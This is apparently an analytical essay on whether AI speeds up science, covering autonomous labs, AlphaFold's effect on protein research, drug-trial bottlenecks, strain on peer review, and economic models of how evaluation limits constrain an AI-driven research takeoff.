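|---|---|
| Recipes tried | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | About 106 |
| Compounds made, after the correction | 36 |
| Compounds new to science, according to Leeman and colleagues | 0 |

The robots did test the recipes, but the weakness was in verification, which took outside chemists several months and the journal more than two years. Part of that verification could have been quick. An automated comparison in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* took a few seconds to find a close match in a database of known crystals for each of the 43 compounds that the team reported in full or in part. A close match is not always the same compound, but it shows which claims an expert should examine first.

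*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 automated laboratories and instruments and recommends counting attempts, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. A robot can carry out its instructions perfectly on a contaminated sample, and a system rewarded for speed may produce more measurements without better evidence. The A-Lab also had practical limits, since it handled only materials that survive in open air and could not regrind a sample and heat it again. When people reground and reheated samples by hand, they made two more of the target materials.

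A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers has no value as evidence, though it is often cited as proof that AI shifted materials scientists' work from generating ideas to evaluating them. MIT, where he was a doctoral student, disowned the paper in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data.

### Predicted proteins and real experiments

Biologists have better evidence on what happens when fast predictions become available alongside slow measurements. Finding the three-dimensional structure of one protein in the laboratory can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, AlphaFold made hundreds of thousands of predicted structures available almost overnight.

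Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the number of experimental protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's predictions became available, though they had expected that laboratories might stop measuring structures they could now look up. Researchers used the predictions as starting points for interpreting their X-ray data. By 2024, among X-ray structures that had no similar solved protein and relied on a starting model, more than half used one from AlphaFold.

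Hill and Stein then looked at the research that builds on these structures. Only 8 percent of the roughly 570,000 proteins in their database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so the predictions provided major new information about the other 92 percent. Research papers on these unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on the solved ones, and the relative increase reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, and papers on the unsolved proteins were about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold. This is convincing evidence that missing structures had been holding back basic research.

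Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research, measured by published experiments testing whether small molecules bind to proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many such experiments private. The most likely explanation is that biologists must first work out what a protein does in a disease, which its shape alone does not show.

It is less clear whether AlphaFold has also led laboratories to study more novel proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts poorly. Experimental structures rose by 41 percent for a fully covered protein, but the increase came from further work on proteins that laboratories had already solved. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and their structures were closer to known ones.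 Sun, Choi and Yin, however, examined 245,396 experimental structures and concluded that AlphaFold moved attention towards more novel proteins.

Hill and Stein's result is compatible with either, because a biologist can use a protein's predicted structure to write about its function without measuring the structure. Mohnen and Gans worry about the next generation of AI, which will learn from what laboratories measure now. If they are right, the data will contain more detail about familiar proteins and fewer examples of unfamiliar ones.

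### Fourteen leads, two of them real

Drug companies had to sort through machine-made leads long before language models. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease and lists the genes that differ. The list suggests drug targets but doesn't explain what the genes do. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) found that the average study reports 14 new links between genes and a disease, 12 of which prove false in later, larger studies.

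After a study reported a link between a gene and a disease, patent applications on that pair more than doubled. Over a third of the applications pursued false leads, and those rarely led to new drugs or highly cited patents. Picking at random would have sent about 86 percent of applications to false leads, so companies did far better than chance, perhaps partly because real links look stronger from the start.

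Companies that had never published research on the gene reacted more strongly to the news and were more likely to choose a false lead. Those that knew the gene, even from work on another disease, made fewer investments and chose better ones. Being able to judge whether a link made biological sense seemed to matter. The amount of past research didn't explain the difference.

Suppose testing one lead costs $10 million. A company that tests all 14 spends $140 million to find two real ones, while a company whose biologists can rule out nine of the false leads without testing them finds the same two for $50 million. Free predictions therefore favour companies that already have expertise, at least while tests are expensive. Tranchero's data are about statistical studies rather than AI systems, but Bazzichi and colleagues cite similar findings that AI in drug discovery has helped most in firms with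 deep knowledge of the field.

### Nine years after discovery

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, of which discovery takes three and tests in animals and people, together with regulatory review, take nine. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take nine years, a saving of a quarter. More generally, if a fraction f of the time becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

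times faster. With f at one quarter, even an infinite k gives only 1.33.

Clinical trials come in phases because nobody should give an untried drug to thousands of people. In phase 1, a small group takes rising doses, and doctors wait after each increase to check for side effects. Phase 2 looks for a benefit in patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of people, because a moderate benefit is hard to tell from chance in a small group.

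Much of the delay in phase 3 comes from waiting for patients to get ill or recover. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 400 heart attacks to give a clear answer, and 4 percent of the patients have one each year. The trial could follow 5,000 patients for two years or 10,000 for one. But if the drug takes two years to have an effect, the one-year trial will miss it however many patients it enrols. Doctors can sometimes measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol, but the result is then only as reliable as the link between cholesterol and heart attacks.

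Other delays could be shorter. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that recruiting patients can take years and ethics approval can take months. He describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from designing a drug to having experimental data in 24 hours. It tests on cells and mice, and saves time by running its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the six parts of its system.

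Faster discovery also doesn't make drugs less likely to fail. PharmaTimes' *Seize the way* (2026) reports that up to 90 percent of drugs that enter trials never reach the market. Drug candidates are already plentiful. McKinsey's *Bold moves, bolder vision* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 3,200 in 2012 to 6,100 in 2022, while the United States approves about 43 new drugs a year.

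Better selection could therefore save more than faster discovery. The table uses illustrative figures, with phases lasting 1.5, 2.5 and 3 years. In the first row, 50 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 40 percent of those pass phase 2 and 50 percent of those pass phase 3, so 10 of every 100 succeed. In the second row, the phase 1 pass rate rises to 80 percent. In the third, the phase 2 rate rises by the same proportion, to 64 percent.

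| | Enter phase 1 | Enter phase 2 | Enter phase 3 | Succeed | Years of trials per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 33.5 |
| More pass phase 1 | 100 | 80 | 32 | 16 | 27.9 |
| More pass phase 2 | 100 | 50 | 32 | 16 | 23.2 |

Both improvements give 16 successes, but the second needs fewer trials because safer molecules that don't work still take up places in phase 2. Instant discovery would not change the first row, although each success would arrive three years earlier.

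The early record of AI-designed drugs looks more like the second row. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only about 40 percent had passed phase 2, which is ordinary, though the phase 2 sample was very small. Insilico Medicine's treatment for a scarring lung disease is one of the most advanced of these drugs. The company took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule, but results from the 71-patient phase 2 trial didn't appear until several years later, in 2025.

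That pattern makes sense if AI has so far been better at designing molecules than at choosing targets. A molecule can be safe, easy to absorb and bind its target protein well, yet still fail in phase 2 because the protein has little to do with the disease. A company that recognized the poor target at the start would avoid years of development and a failed trial in patients.

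## Journals, reviewers and what scientists report

Peer review requires the attention of experts, who mostly do it unpaid, but no clinical trials or lab experiments. AI has made papers much easier to write, but someone qualified still has to read each one.

### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify research that had used AI from each paper's title and abstract, and its classifications mostly matched those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent. The most common methods in them included neural networks and older statistical tools, so "AI" here rarely means a chatbot that proposes ideas.

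Scientists who had used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not. But a large gap could exist even if AI had no effect, because people who write many papers have more chances to use AI in at least one. Suppose half of all scientists write 3 papers in their careers, the other half write 30, and every paper has a 2 percent chance of using AI. About 6 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second would use AI at least once. The AI users would then average 27 papers, and everyone else would average 13.

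Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and found that the AI users still published more. They take this as a sign that AI itself helps, but accept that they have not fully established the cause. The comparison can't rule out later differences, such as a large grant that pays for both more staff and more computing.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, identified the words it used more often, and looked for those words in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that looked machine-assisted, then compared the change in the author's output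 with that of similar non-adopters. Output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53 percent on the biology server bioRxiv and by 60 percent on the social science server SSRN.

Kusumegi and colleagues could detect adoption of language models only when an author posted a paper, so they were more likely to detect it during a busy spell, when output would have been high anyway. They acknowledge this problem and do not claim that adoption caused the increase in output. However, the increase was largest among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. Output rose by 43 to 89 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. A busy spell would not obviously produce that difference, so language models probably did save authors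 a lot of writing time.

### Polished writing stops helping

Editors and reviewers have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful research. To test whether this still works, Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of preprint abstracts by the length of their sentences and words. Preprints with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

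Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, 20 of them good, and has time to read 50 closely. If 30 percent of the 50 most polished papers are good, an editor who reads those finds 15 of the 20. If polish no longer predicts quality, choosing by polish is no better than choosing at random, and the editor finds 10 on average. If polished papers have become less likely to be good and the editor doesn't realize it, the editor finds fewer than that.

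These data can't show that the AI-assisted research was weaker, because both measures of quality depend on reviewers. If reviewers disliked prose that seemed machine-written, the same pattern would appear even if the research was sound. Either way, writing has become less useful for screening papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university instead, which would undo some of the benefit for researchers who write in a second language.

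### More papers, and newer reviewers

*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, the conference that gave every fully reviewed paper an AI review, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its programme committee, which reviews the papers, tripled to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third, though at least two thirds of the members had not served the year before. Many may have reviewed elsewhere, but a committee can't triple in a year without taking on less experienced people. Verma notes that early-career researchers already do much of the reviewing.

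ICLR faces a bigger jump in submissions. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) put the number for its 2027 meeting at 60,000, and a post he shared said this exceeded the total for all previous years combined. In 2024, the conference's 7,243 submissions received about 28,000 reviews, or nearly four each. At the same rate, 60,000 submissions would need about 230,000 reviews. At three hours each, these would take nearly 400 years of full-time work, which the conference has to fit into a few months. Hiemstra calls using AI reviewers "completely insane" and suggests that conferences invite their speakers instead.

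Finding willing reviewers is also hard. The NeurIPS (2026) machine-learning conference invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, to judge 477 workshop proposals, and recruited 353.

These are all conferences in AI, a booming field, so they would have grown rapidly even if nobody had used a language model to write. For this reason, Kusumegi and colleagues left out papers in the core areas of AI research.

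### How a queue behaves near capacity

A small rise in submissions can cause a very large rise in waiting. Suppose an editor can handle c papers a month on average, and a papers arrive. If papers arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random, the standard formula for the average time from submission to decision is

T = 1 / (c − a) months.

The table shows the result for an editor who can handle ten papers a month.

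| Papers arriving each month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 7 | 10 days |
| 8 | 15 days |
| 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 2 months |
| 9.9 | 10 months |
| 11 | Keeps growing |

Increasing submissions from 9 papers a month to 9.5, a rise of less than 6 percent, doubles the wait. An editor with spare time can catch up after a busy week, but one who is nearly at capacity carries the delay forward to every later paper. If all authors increased their output by 36 percent, as adopters on arXiv did, an editor receiving 7 papers a month would receive about 9.5, and the wait would grow from ten days to two months. Real journals spread papers over many editors and reviewers, so their waits would differ, but they would still rise steeply near capacity.

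Conferences have fixed dates, so they can't let papers wait. When submissions rise, each paper has to get less care unless the organizers find more reviewers. If 10,000 reviewers each give 12 hours, and every paper needs three reviews, reviewers can spend four hours per review on 10,000 papers but only two on 20,000.

Rejected papers add to the reviewing load because authors resubmit many of them. If reviewers reject a share q of papers and authors resubmit a share s of those, each new paper needs an average of 1/(1 − q × s) rounds of review. If reviewers reject three quarters of papers and authors resubmit 80 percent of those, the average is 2.5 rounds. If AI makes revision so easy that authors resubmit 90 percent, the average rises to 3.1, which is 23 percent more reviewing for the same number of new papers.

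### New rules for authors and reviewers

Some organizations have responded by limiting what people may submit. In October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. This saves arXiv's moderators work by leaving the evaluation to journal and conference reviewers. NeurIPS limited each person to organizing two workshop proposals for 2026.

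Others try to increase the supply of reviews. The *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* set out reviewing requirements, rewards and penalties at ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for research on language technology.

ICLR is trying to help authors find more of their own mistakes. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that authors could get private AI feedback for a week in September, and reviewers will never see it. When authors tried the tool at the ICML conference, 35 percent of respondents with theoretical results said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent of those with experimental results ran new experiments because of it. Fixing a gap before submission saves several reviewers from each having to find it. But if the tool also makes weak papers look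 better, reviewers will find them harder to recognize.

Some rules on AI writing have loosened. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for its 2026 meeting but allows it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). The conference has also set clearer limits on using AI in reviewing.

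Limits of that kind are hard to enforce. PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints, expects humans to write the reviews. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that some reviews there seem to be written by AI, although nobody has declared it. Other reviewers declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews very quickly. Readers can't judge from a disclosure how carefully the reviewer read the paper.

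The best evidence on compliance comes from ICML 2026, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5 percent of survey respondents under the ban had used a model anyway. Under the looser policy, 36.5 percent of respondents had used one in a way the policy explicitly forbade. Only 1,486 people answered the anonymous survey, and reviewers who broke the rules may have been more or less likely to respond, so the true rates are uncertain.

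The policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, though reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. AI could still affect reviews, because the two groups may not have differed much in their use of it. For example, if 23 percent of reviewers used AI under the ban and 60 percent did under the looser policy, the comparison would pick up only 37 percent of any effect of AI. The result does suggest that a ban changes little when reviewers can easily ignore it.

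### A longer list of untested hypotheses

Publication records miss ideas that never become papers, so researchers have also asked scientists directly. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 637 American and British scientists whose growing backlogs were described earlier. They also analysed about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of specialized scientific AI models.

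Hall worries that the survey included too many frequent AI users because it recruited people through online panels. About 93 percent of respondents used AI at least sometimes. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58 percent did, up from 37 percent a year earlier. AI use is rising fast, so part of the gap may be because the panel survey was done later.

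Google also had a stake in the results. Fifteen of the 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind, which sell or develop AI for scientists. The bottleneck finding reflects less well on AI than the time savings do, but it fits what the company already believed. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) had called validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

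The headline saving of nearly seven hours a week is an average for only those scientists who reported saving time, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The Chinese outlet DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) puts that group at about three quarters of the sample. If the rest saved nothing, the average for all 637 would be about five hours. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output, which is at least an hour and three quarters for someone saving seven hours.

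Compared with three years earlier, 41 percent of respondents reported a larger backlog of untested ideas and about 25 percent a smaller one. These answers can't show whether discovery has sped up or slowed down. Suppose a laboratory used to propose 60 ideas a year and test 50, so its backlog grew by 10. If it now proposes 150 and tests 75, its backlog grows by 75 a year even though it tests 50 percent more ideas than before. A laboratory that still proposes 60 but tests only 40 because a machine broke would also report a growing backlog. A shrinking backlog is just as ambiguous, since a group may have tested its old ideas or given up on them.

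The quality of the waiting ideas also matters, because a backlog of poor ideas does little harm if scientists can recognize them. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu says that the study did not examine the ideas' quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

More than 80 percent of respondents said that their own or their laboratory's output had grown over the past three years. This agrees with the publication data, but respondents may have been thinking of papers, and the preprint data suggest that the number of papers can grow because writing them has become easier.

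OpenAI's study has similar limits. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that they followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This measure doesn't depend on scientists' memory, but it counts requests for clarification as follow-ups and leaves out any checking done in the laboratory. Liao and colleagues also report that 98 percent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this figure comes from 250 people imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

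### Wider reading, safer projects

Hao and colleagues found that batches of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than batches of non-AI papers. If AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, the range should be wider. They measured it by converting papers into lists of numbers, much as Si and colleagues did with AI-generated ideas, and calculating how widely each batch was spread. AI papers also covered a narrower range in more than 70 percent of some two hundred subfields.

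Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison doesn't establish that, because it is between two kinds of paper, not between science before and after AI. Adding a narrow group of papers to a wide one cannot reduce the range of topics they cover together. The range would shrink only if scientists wrote the AI papers instead of more unusual ones. That may well happen, but the 4.63 percent figure doesn't measure it.

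Their explanation for the narrower focus is more convincing. Scientists use AI mostly where data are plentiful, so AI research concentrates on questions that already have good data. Papers that cite the same AI paper are also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests groups may be working on the same problem without building on each other's results.

Kusumegi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. After adopting language models, authors were 12 percent more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. But Hao and colleagues studied the topics of research that used AI as a method, while Kusumegi and colleagues studied the references of people who used it to write. Both findings can be true, since a scientist can read more widely and still choose a familiar problem.

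In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, over 60 percent of respondents said AI had broadened their outlook or led them to more ambitious topics, but nearly half said it pushed them towards safer, more incremental projects. Fewer than 30 percent said they had become more willing to take on risky, unfamiliar ones. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search nearby ideas while discouraging the search for distant ones. A backlog of untested ideas could strengthen the preference for safe projects, because a laboratory that can run only a few tests has good reason to use them on projects that are likely to work.

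The survey and the publication data differ more on where the bottleneck is. Journals and conferences are short of reviewers, but the surveyed scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint, at 24 percent overall and 30 percent in the physical sciences and engineering. For those who did, peer review comes after the slowest step, and an untested hypothesis seldom becomes a paper for review.

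## Models of how an evaluation limit changes takeoff speed

Scientists who name experiments as their main constraint are describing a weak link, and a short calculation gives the most that unlimited ideas could add in such a field. Suppose generation accounts for a share s of research costs and evaluation for the rest. If generation becomes free and unlimited while evaluation capacity stays the same, output rises by a factor of

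(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. When σ is 0.5 the exponent is one, and the gain is simply 1/(1 − s). A field that spends 30 percent of its budget on generation could raise its output at most 1.43 times, and one that spends half could at most double it. Most of the gain comes early. In the 30 percent case, making generation ten times as productive already raises output 1.37 times.

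Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to the whole economy. If AI did unlimited cognitive work, and if that work made up a third of GDP, an elasticity of 0.5 would give 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, a gain of 50 percent. Unlimited software, at 2 percent of GDP, would add only about 2 percent. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones's published essay puts the gain from replacing half of all inputs at 19 percent. That figure fits the formula if the elasticity is 0.2, whereas GDP would double if it were 0.5.

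| Elasticity of substitution | Generation is 30% of cost | 50% of cost | 90% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.25 | 1.13 times | 1.26 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.43 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 2.9 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity matters a great deal, but there seems to be no good estimate of it for generation and evaluation. It probably differs between fields and rises as laboratories get better at selecting ideas.

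### When the savings pay for more tests

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on three things: the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. His idea production function is

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ).

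Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the survival of heart patients, and r is the amount of work they get done on each task. ζ sets the overall pace, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. θ, which is always negative, sets the strength of the bottlenecks, and a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

Laboratories in this model have a fixed budget and can move money between tasks, so progress speeds up more than the first calculation suggests. If generation used to take 30 percent of the budget and becomes free, the laboratory can buy 43 percent more evaluation. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress speeds up by 1.43 × 1.43, or about 2 times. If generation used to take half the budget, progress speeds up 4 times. This holds only if more money buys more evaluation, as it does in Weitzman's model.

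The next table follows from Jones's equations, again with an elasticity of 0.5. "Cost advantage" means how much more work a dollar buys when AI does the task instead of a person.

| Share of research tasks AI does | AI's cost advantage | Speed of progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 times | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 1 million times | 4.0 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 28 times |
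| 100% | 100 times | 100 times |

An AI system that became vastly better only at proposing ideas would therefore soon stop speeding up research. Jones shows that a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of spending. If machines account for 20 percent of a laboratory's budget, making them 10 percent better speeds up progress by about 2 percent. Tasks in the model have costs but no durations, so the model leaves out time spent waiting for results.

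### The last few weak links

Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over many decades rather than a one-off gain. In their model, automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. But ideas also get harder to find. At the rate they take from Bloom and colleagues, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same percentage growth takes eight times as much research. They set the elasticity at 0.3.

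The March 2026 version of their paper has two main calibrations. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a slightly faster simulation that Charles Jones used in slides from May, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

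The outcome depends on what share of tasks always needs people. If the share is 5 percent, doing unlimited amounts of the other 95 percent multiplies output by 20^(0.3/0.7), or about 3.6. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If only 1 percent of tasks need people, the multiple is about 7. If none do, output has no ceiling and growth explodes. In the private-business calibration, the paths with and without tasks that always need people look the same for 75 years, so even decades of growth statistics would not show which path the economy was on.

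The long-run result is also fragile. Growth explodes if a number that combines all the feedback in the model is above one. That number is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With the population growing 1 percent a year, 0.95 implies that growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, while 0.90 would imply 9 percent. The calibration relies on estimates of how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call this measurement "heroic", and the feedback number could easily be off by more than 0.05.

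### A singularity within six years

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much faster takeoff. They model several kinds of research that feed into each other, so better software helps chip designers and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

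A version with only one kind of research shows how the condition works. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the stock of computing power, so C × A is the number of AI researchers a company can run. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is productivity per researcher. Growth is explosive if λ > β.

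Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Each time efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by 41 percent. Ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by 19 percent, leaving a net rise of 15 percent. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, it becomes infinite in the equation after about four and a half years. If β is 0.7 instead, the growth rate falls with every doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The infinite result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

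Several feedback loops can be explosive together even if none is explosive alone. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how many times AI software improves twofold when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress accelerates if the answer is above one. The paper's estimate is around one, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 after accounting for limits on computing for experiments. It gives a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone would be enough for progress to accelerate. The chance rises to 75 percent when chip design is included, and to 90 percent when robots also build chip factories. These figures all ignore regulation and other human bottlenecks.

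In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The weak-link formula helps explain why. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can reach at most 20 times its original level when people still do 5 percent of the work, and 40 times when they do 2.5 percent. The ceiling therefore doubles every year if AI halves the human share every year, but it stays at 20 times if the human share remains at 5 percent.

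### Why the forecasts differ so much

The two models probably differ most in how fast the human share shrinks. Machines in American private business have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a pace that would halve them in 41 years. In the computer industry the rate is 4.2 percent, which would halve them in about 17 years. Davidson and colleagues' simulation instead starts with software research already fully automated. That includes evaluation, since a research field isn't fully automated if people still have to decide which results to believe. The six-year forecast therefore assumes that the evaluation problem in software research has been solved, and is not evidence that it will be.

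*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists other assumptions in Jones and Tonetti's model that hold growth down. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks, whereas real companies have strong incentives to work on their bottlenecks. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research speeding up AI research in particular. And it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow far faster than the human workforce.

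In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because of a prediction that robots will match people at general labour by about 2030. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That seems only half right, because robots would remove the shortage of technicians, but a battery cell would still take months to test. If such waiting is essential, the elasticity still determines how much the delay holds back everything else.

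### Experiments that wait for other experiments

AI research needs no furnaces or patients, and some of its ideas are easy to evaluate, as the quick scoring in TasteVal showed. Others need a long training run on thousands of processors, and doubling the number of AI researchers at a company doesn't give it more processors.

Even a company with unlimited processors would have to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them over several rounds. AI experiments are also sequential, since each step of a training run depends on the previous step and researchers often need one result before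 they can design the next experiment. They can't try every possible setting of a model at once either, because a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) of them.

Suppose a company tests several versions of a model side by side, keeps the best and builds the next round on it. If the gains follow the exponential distribution from the recipe model, the best of 10 versions gains 2.9 times as much as the average version, and the best of 1,000 gains 7.5 times as much. Testing a hundred times as many versions therefore makes progress only about 2.6 times as fast. Cutting each round from three months to three weeks would make it more than four times as fast.

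The need to coordinate also limits how many researchers are useful, because a million AI researchers have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model can share code and notes instantly, but they have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Whether AI progress explodes therefore depends partly on how fast the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, full automation raises the growth rate once and progress never explodes. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the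 same problem to find when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### A minimum time for each generation

Ord derives a similar limit mathematically. Equations like the one for software efficiency treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time, a singularity, only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are.

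Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

Suppose an evaluation limit means that nobody can design, train and test a new generation in less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, as before, but after that there are four doublings a year. Speed then rises 16-fold each year, which is only exponential growth but still an extremely fast takeoff. If the minimum were two years, the doublings would not accelerate at all. An evaluation limit can therefore rule out a singularity with little practical effect, or prevent takeoff entirely,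 depending on how long the slowest essential test takes.

That minimum might also rise. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, lists increasing validation costs among the factors that could hold back long-term growth. If every generation doubled capability but took longer to test than the one before, growth would be slower than exponential.

Ord thinks a likely path is that growth accelerates while AI shortens the loop, continues at a fast but steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI nears some ceiling. He notes that some loops are already very short. An AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes.

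### What METR found in November

METR, which evaluates AI models, has published some of the best evidence on whether AI research is accelerating. It had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

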